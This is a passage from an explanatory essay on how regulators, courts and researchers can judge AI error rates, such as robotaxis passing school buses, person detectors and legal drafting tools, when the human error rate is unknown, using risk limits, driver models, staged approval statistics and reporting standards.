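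*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) examined which machine errors people mind most. Thirty-three participants watched image sequences of people near railway tracks. Red highlights, which Müller had placed by hand, marked the people an AI had supposedly detected. Participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100. The average rating was 95.0 when the AI found everyone, 66.2 when it missed people who were hard to see, and 53.9 when it missed people in plain view.

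Missing easily visible people therefore lowered the AI's ratings by another 12 points, much less than the first drop of about 29 points. The missed person's position mattered even more. When the person was hard to see, ratings ranged from 36.3 for someone on the tracks close to the train to 81.9 for someone far away and off the tracks. Participants gave these ratings even though Müller had told them that the AI could not assess danger.

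The easily visible people also tended to be closer to the train, which complicates the comparison between the two kinds of miss. When the missed person was on the tracks and close, participants rated the obvious misses higher (44.9) than the understandable ones (36.3), but at greater distances they rated the obvious misses lower. The experiment had no human train drivers for comparison, so it shows that people care about the kind of error a machine makes, but not that they would forgive a driver for the same error.

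Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, measured behaviour instead of ratings. They showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams, with errors on either the easy or the hard ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them $0.50 if it succeeded. They bid $0.27 on average after seeing one error and $0.21 after five. Bids averaged $0.23 when the errors were on easy diagrams and $0.25 when they were on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues had expected a larger difference because two earlier studies found that people judge a system to be less accurate if it fails at something easy. They suggest that people may accept a tool that fails in ways a person wouldn't, as long as they can predict when it will fail, as they do with calculators.

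### Bias or sound inference

Some of the harshness is a reasonable response to evidence. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022) describes two experiments in which people chose between an AI and a human forecaster. Participants abandoned the AI when its error was larger than they expected from a person, not merely larger than they expected from the AI. They did not abandon it if they learned that both had made the same error before. The paper calls this behavior quite rational. But where nobody has measured the human rate, people can only guess how large an error to expect from a person. If their guess is close to zero, they will reject a better machine even when they reason correctly.

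An odd error can also be a sign of further faults. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 5% of person detectors have a serious general defect. In a short test, a defective detector has a 20% chance of missing someone in plain view, and a sound one has a 0.5% chance. Such a miss is 40 times as likely from a defective detector, so it raises the probability of a defect from 5% to 68%. If the chance of missing someone half hidden behind a post is 40% for a defective detector and 20% for a sound one, that miss raises the probability only to about 10%. Rating both misses alike would ignore this evidence about whether the detector is defective.

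We reason about people in the same way. Schneier and Sanders observe that people rarely make mistakes that seem random and incomprehensible, and that such mistakes often indicate more serious problems. They add that we tend not to put people who make them in charge of important decisions. If a train driver failed to see someone standing in plain view, the railway would presumably want the driver's eyes tested.

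An error can also justify a stronger response when a machine makes it than when a person does, even if the two are equally dangerous. When a Waymo enters a closed lane, we learn something about 4,488 vehicles, rather than about one driver as we would with a taxi.

Researchers don't need a human baseline to test whether an odd error predicts others. They could take systems with similar overall error rates, separate those that had made odd errors from those that had made only understandable ones, and count each group's failures on new tasks. The answer may vary. On the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam, a model that failed one version of a question was only slightly more likely to fail the others, which suggests that some odd errors are fairly isolated.

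Judging a machine harshly after an error is more clearly a bias if the judgment stays the same after good test results. If a defect made a detector miss one plainly visible person in 100, the chance of 1,000 independent trials without a miss would be about 1 in 23,000. Someone who still suspected that defect after 1,000 trials without a miss under realistic conditions would need a reason other than the original error.

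## How can a system be approved while the human rate is unknown?

Regulators often have to decide whether to approve a system before anyone has measured how often people make the same errors. Some approval standards set a limit on the system's own risk, which doesn't require knowing the human rate, and others compare the system with an imagined good driver. Neither kind shows whether the system makes a particular error more or less often than people do.

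### Limits on risk

Aircraft makers have to show that any system failure that could destroy an airliner is "extremely improbable". *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, defines this as a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour for each such type of failure. The limit is one in ten million per flight hour for failures that could kill or seriously injure a few people.

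The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a rough accident rate of the 1960s. British regulators who were preparing to certify Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, and estimated that hazards in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They then assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 types of catastrophic system failure, and gave each an equal share:

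10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹

The limit therefore began as a baseline, although it described aviation as a whole rather than the errors of pilots.

The FAA does not accept a calculated probability on its own. Even a figure below one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. By the same rule, a robotaxi company could not use a calculation to dismiss an error its cars had already made. The FAA also considers it infeasible to calculate how often flight and maintenance crews make errors. If specialists agree that a crew would recognise a warning and could respond without excessive workload, the analysis may treat the response as successful, which amounts to the zero assumption for that step.

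Railways and other industries use limits based on the risks people already live with. Junietz, Steininger and Winner (2019), in *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving*, applied three principles from a European railway standard to automated driving on German motorways:

- ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", sets a level above which a risk is unacceptable and another below which nobody need act. Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk as far as the costs and benefits justify.
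- Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) starts from the death rate at about age ten, when people are least likely to die. One technical system may add at most a twentieth of that rate.
- GAMAB, from the French for "generally at least as good", requires a new system to be no riskier than the one it replaces.

The table converts their figures into one person's yearly risk of death. The GAMAB row assumes 4,000 km of motorway driving a year.

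| Limit | Yearly risk of death |
|---|---|
| ALARP, upper level | 1 in 10,000 |
| GAMAB, German motorways | about 1 in 160,000 |
| MEM | 1 in 400,000 |
| ALARP, lower level | 1 in 10 million |

MEM would require a car about 2.4 times as safe as human drivers on these roads, while the upper ALARP level would allow one 16 times as dangerous. Junietz and colleagues also argue that the limit should depend on who bears the risk. People who choose to ride in an automated car benefit from it, but passers-by may not. The researchers therefore propose a limit for passers-by of one death per four million people a year from all automated cars combined, so each car would have to become safer as the number of cars grew. They estimate that this limit would become stricter than the one for users once Germany had about 1.6 million automated cars.

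GAMAB requires a reference system. Braband, in *Approach for a Risk Analysis for Automated Train Operation*, expects that neither reference systems nor codes of practice will cover many of the hazards of automated trains in Germany. According to Global Railway Review, the usual fallback is to estimate the risk explicitly and judge it by a principle such as ALARP or MEM.

ALARP and MEM don't require a human error rate, but the limits above cover only deaths, so they don't restrict invented court cases or illegal passes of school buses that hurt nobody. A system can also meet these limits and still be much worse than people. For example, if an AI system exposed everyone in a country of 80 million to the maximum risk MEM allows, about 200 people a year would die, even if the people it replaced had caused only five deaths a year.

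### The careful and competent driver

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) compares automated vehicles with a standard of good driving instead of a measured average. It requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without those vehicles. This part of the Act is not yet in force. According to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026), consultation on a draft of the principles was to close on 9 September 2026, and the final version is due before Parliament in 2027.

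The government's consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), explains why the draft has no numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Early fleets would be too small to show whether they met it. Safety also varies between types of road, police data are unreliable in some regions, and collision figures are available only after the vehicles are on the road. The draft therefore lists ten principles, most of them about behaviour, such as obeying traffic law and anticipating hazards.

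The United Nations took a similar approach when its vehicle regulation forum adopted rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). According to UN News (2026), a system must match or exceed a competent human driver, and its maker must monitor it after deployment. The draft rules rely more on monitoring and a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a description reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs.

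Nobody has precisely defined the careful and competent driver. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a definition based on drivers skilled enough to enter training as driving examiners, and British officials have adapted the framework that examiners use in driving tests. The British government reasons that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, they will collectively be as safe as such drivers. A driving test can't provide the evidence needed to support that conclusion for rare errors. An examiner can judge whether a car steers smoothly and gives cyclists room, but even a month-long test reveals almost nothing about an error that occurs once in 100,000 encounters.

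The standard is most useful where the right behaviour is beyond dispute. A careful and competent American driver stops for a school bus, so the standard's rate for failing to stop is close to zero, whatever real drivers do. Unlike the zero assumption, which is a belief about people, this is a rule for the system. It is a mistake only if someone uses it to conclude that the system is worse than the drivers it replaces. The British law also leaves some room for error, since under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* a vehicle drives "legally" if it has "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction", a definition that contains no number.

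### Computing what a model driver would do

Engineers can define the model person precisely with a set of equations. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves on motorways but may ask a person to take over. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's research centre, describes the regulation's two driver models, which cover three types of motorway event. The system has to avoid any crash that the models identify as preventable.

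To apply such a model, an analyst starts with a recording of a conflict that gives each vehicle's position and speed from moment to moment. The analyst replaces the automated car with one driven by the model and leaves the other vehicles on their recorded paths. The model specifies what counts as danger, how long the driver takes to start braking, and how hard the car brakes. If v is the speed at which the car is closing on the vehicle ahead, t the delay and a the deceleration, the driver needs a gap of

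vt + v²/(2a)

Suppose another car cuts in 20 metres ahead, travelling 10 metres per second more slowly. A model driver who starts braking after 1.2 seconds, at 7 metres per second squared, needs 12 + 7.1 = 19.1 metres and just avoids a crash. With a delay of 1.4 seconds, the driver needs 21.1 metres and hits the other car at a relative speed of about 4 metres per second. These settings are made up, and the formula ignores the time that brakes take to reach full force, but the example shows that a difference of a fifth of a second in the model driver's delay can determine whether the system has to avoid the crash.

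The calculation gives one answer for each conflict, although some drivers would avoid the crash and others wouldn't. The regulation's models also don't closely match how people drive. In simulations of 38 near-crashes from SHRP 2 in which another vehicle cut in, both models responded rather differently from the recorded drivers, and one generally braked later. If a model brakes too late, a system could pass despite crashes that people would avoid. But near-crashes are a biased test, because they include only conflicts in which the human driver avoided a collision.

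Waymo compares its system with a more demanding model, a driver who is never impaired and always watches the conflict. The British consultation paper says that an "ideal human driver" of this kind may resemble a careful and competent one under some definitions. The model is a reasonable target, but it leaves out distraction, one of the main things a human error rate would have to include.

Waymo has also tested its software on crashes that people had. Chen and Shladover describe a simulation of 72 fatal crashes around Chandler, Arizona, with the software replacing human drivers. The software avoided or mitigated every crash except those in which another vehicle hit its car from behind. This sample has the opposite bias to the near-crashes, since it contains only conflicts that ended badly. It also can't include situations that only the software would get into. Measuring how often people fail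 would require data on all conflicts of a given kind, whatever their outcome.

### Every situation or total harm

Koopman applies the model person to one situation at a time. In each one, a robotaxi should be no more dangerous than a careful and competent driver. If it can't meet that standard in a clear-cut case, the company should remove that case from the system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work. For school buses, Koopman suggests avoiding known routes and stops at the relevant times, or treating every stopped bus as if children were getting on or off.

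The case for this view is that a good overall record doesn't excuse a danger the company could avoid. A human driver can't contest a school bus ticket by pointing to years of safe driving. Waymo's cars may prevent many injuries elsewhere, but they could do that without driving past stopped school buses, and the children at the bus stop haven't agreed to bear the risk. Koopman's criterion can also be applied without a human error rate, because everyone knows what the careful driver would do.

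The opposing view is that approval should depend on total harm. Junietz and colleagues quote a German ethics commission that asked for "a positive balance of risks" compared with human driving, and they argue that delay could lead to more deaths. They cite Airbus figures showing that each new generation of airliners began with a higher fatal accident rate than the aircraft already flying, but had the lowest rate within five to ten years. A regulator that insisted on equal safety in every situation from the first day might have grounded the aircraft that later became the safest. But airlines improved under a strict system of reporting and investigation, and robotaxi companies would have to match it for the comparison to hold.

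A made-up example shows where the two views conflict. Suppose that human drivers in a city would cause 100 deaths a year, and robotaxis making the same trips would cause 20. In one situation, however, robotaxis would cause three deaths and people only one.

| Decision | Deaths per year |
|---|---|
| Ban robotaxis | 100 |
| Allow robotaxis everywhere | 20 |
| Leave only that situation to human drivers | 18 |
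| Leave all driving at the hours when it arises, a tenth of the total, to human drivers | about 26 |

A ban would be a terrible choice, but a company that could withdraw its cars from just that situation would have no good reason to refuse. Withdrawing them for whole hours, as Austin's school district asked, would lead to more deaths in this example, though with different numbers it could lead to fewer. It seems best to use total harm to decide whether a system may operate at all, and Koopman's criterion to decide where, as long as the company can withdraw it from only the situation concerned. The British draft partly combines the two, since it calls for safer roads overall and no disproportionate increase in risk for any group of road users.

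### Approval in stages

If nobody can establish a system's error rate in advance, a regulator can let it operate on a small scale and expand as evidence accumulates. California issues permits in three stages: testing with a safety driver in the car, testing with only remote supervision, and commercial service. Chen and Shladover found a weakness in the last stage, where companies had to report only crashes to the motor vehicle department and so stopped reporting mileage to it just when that mileage was about to grow.

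Suppose a regulator wants to show, with 95% confidence, that a robotaxi illegally passes a stopped school bus less than once in 100,000 encounters. By the rule of three, this takes about 300,000 encounters without a failure. If one failure occurs, the required number is the one at which a system exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of failing once or not at all. Writing m for the number of failures expected at the limit,

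e^(−m)(1 + m) = 0.05

which gives m ≈ 4.74, or about 474,000 encounters. With two failures it would take about 630,000. All these figures assume independent encounters.

They also assume that the regulator fixes the length of the test in advance. If the company may stop at 300,000 encounters with a clean record, or continue to 474,000 after one failure, a system exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%, because it has two ways to pass. Requiring 350,000 clean encounters, or 518,000 with one failure, would bring the chance back to 5%. A system ten times safer than the limit would pass this stricter test about 91% of the time, and one twice as safe about 31% of the time.

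The table divides the approval into stages. For simplicity, it uses the counts for a clean record. It also assumes that each car meets one stopped school bus a week, based on the rough estimate from Waymo's public statements.

| Stage | Clean encounters required | Rate ruled out | School weeks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cars with safety drivers | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 30 |
| 500 driverless cars | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 60 |
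| 3,000 driverless cars | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |

The whole process would take about five school years. A company could shorten it by sending cars along school bus routes, if the encounters with buses there resembled ordinary ones. In the first stage, the regulator should count a failure whenever the safety driver has to stop the car from passing a bus.

Approving a system in stages reduces the harm done while its true failure rate is still unknown. If that rate were one in 1,000, a fleet of 3,000 cars would illegally pass about three buses every week, but the system would have only a 5% chance of completing the first stage without a failure.

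The regulator should decide what would trigger a halt before each stage begins. Some triggers can be based on the number of failures. A system exactly at the limit of one in 100,000 would have about a 5% chance of failing at least once in its first 5,000 encounters, and about a 2% chance of failing at least twice in its first 20,000. Either result is a reason to stop and investigate. Frequent checks will cause some false alarms, but a short pause around school buses does little harm compared with a fault that continues.

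Other triggers shouldn't depend on the rate. The regulator should halt operation around school buses if a car nearly hits a child, if the same failure appears in several cars within days, or if a failure returns after the company has declared it fixed. Missing logs should also trigger a halt, because without complete logs nobody knows how many times the cars have encountered a school bus. If the company can't reliably keep its cars away from school buses, the halt has to cover more of the service.

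### When the software changes

Evidence about one version of a program may not apply to the next. Koopman points out that Waymo's cars drove most of their first 100 million miles on other versions of its software, and that the school bus failures involved something the cars had previously seemed able to do.

Restarting the count after every release would be the safest policy, but it could make it impossible to show that a system meets the limit. If 3,000 cars together meet 3,000 stopped buses a week and the company updates its software every six weeks, each version has only 18,000 encounters. Even if a version made no errors, that would rule out only error rates above one in 6,000.

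Aviation has a more flexible rule. For any modification to a certified aircraft, the FAA expects at least an assessment of how the change affects the existing safety analysis. The result may be a short statement that the old analysis still applies, or a requirement for new evidence. A robotaxi company could similarly run the old and new software on the same recorded encounters. If they behaved differently in 200 of 300,000 encounters, reviewers could examine those 200. If the new version drove on in any of them when it should have waited, the company would have to correct it and start again. The other vehicles in a recording can't react to the new software, so the company should also release each version to a small part of the fleet first.

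After fixing the cause of a failure, a company should either keep both the failure and the clean encounters in the count or start again from zero. Removing only the failure would bias the result, since the clean encounters came from the same faulty version.

### What a report should state

A regulator, court or hospital can judge a system without a human baseline only if the report on it makes clear what the evaluators counted. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) examines the rules and guidance on AI in New York's courts. Lawyers have to understand a tool's limitations and check its output carefully, but the error rates they would need mostly don't exist. Some guidance tells legal aid organisations to measure these rates themselves, which produces small studies that nobody can compare.

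Williams calls for a separate failure rate for each legal task rather than one overall figure, and for details of the conditions and the tool's version. A tool might rarely invent a case but often misquote real ones or overlook the most important precedent. Some of these errors are also harder for a reviewer to detect than others. Looking up a citation reveals an invented case, but finding a missing precedent may mean redoing the research. The tool needs to be tested again whenever it or the law changes.

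The paper measures no error rates and argues that statistical methods don't apply to generated documents because each one is unique. That claim seems too strong, and it is hard to reconcile with the call for failure rates. Auditors can sample many drafts from one tool and count the invented cases, as Liu and colleagues did.

The next table shows what a report could state about the hypothetical drafting tool, which invented five cases in 20,000 citations while lawyers invented none in 10,000. The audit details are also hypothetical.

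| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Error type | Citing a court case that does not exist, excluding typos in real citations |
| System and conditions | Tool version, test dates, type of document, access to a case database |
| Opportunities for the system | 20,000 citations in 250 drafts |
| Opportunities for people | 10,000 citations by 100 lawyers working without AI tools |
| Detection | Reviewers looked up every citation without knowing its source, and found all 60 inventions that auditors had planted |
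| Errors found | Five by the tool, none by the lawyers |
| Upper bounds | 5.3 in 10,000 for the tool and 3 in 10,000 for the lawyers, if citations are independent |

The report should then show how the comparison changes with the unknown human rate. This table uses the tool's observed rate of 2.5 in 10,000.

| Assumed human rate | Tool's rate divided by human rate | Change in invented cases per 100,000 citations if the tool replaces lawyers |
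|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 250 | 24.9 more |
| 1 in 100,000 | 25 | 24 more |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5 | 15 more |
| 3 in 10,000, the upper bound | 0.83 | 5 fewer |

Between the first two rows, the ratio falls by a factor of ten, but the number of additional invented cases hardly changes. Once people make an error much less often than the machine, their precise rate has little effect on the decision. The tool's own rate then matters more, and with only five errors recorded, it could be anywhere from 0.8 to 5.8 in 10,000. If a court would reject the tool for adding more than 15 invented cases per 100,000 citations, it needs to know only whether lawyers' rate is above or below one in 10,000. An audit of about 30,000 old citations could settle that if it found no invented cases.
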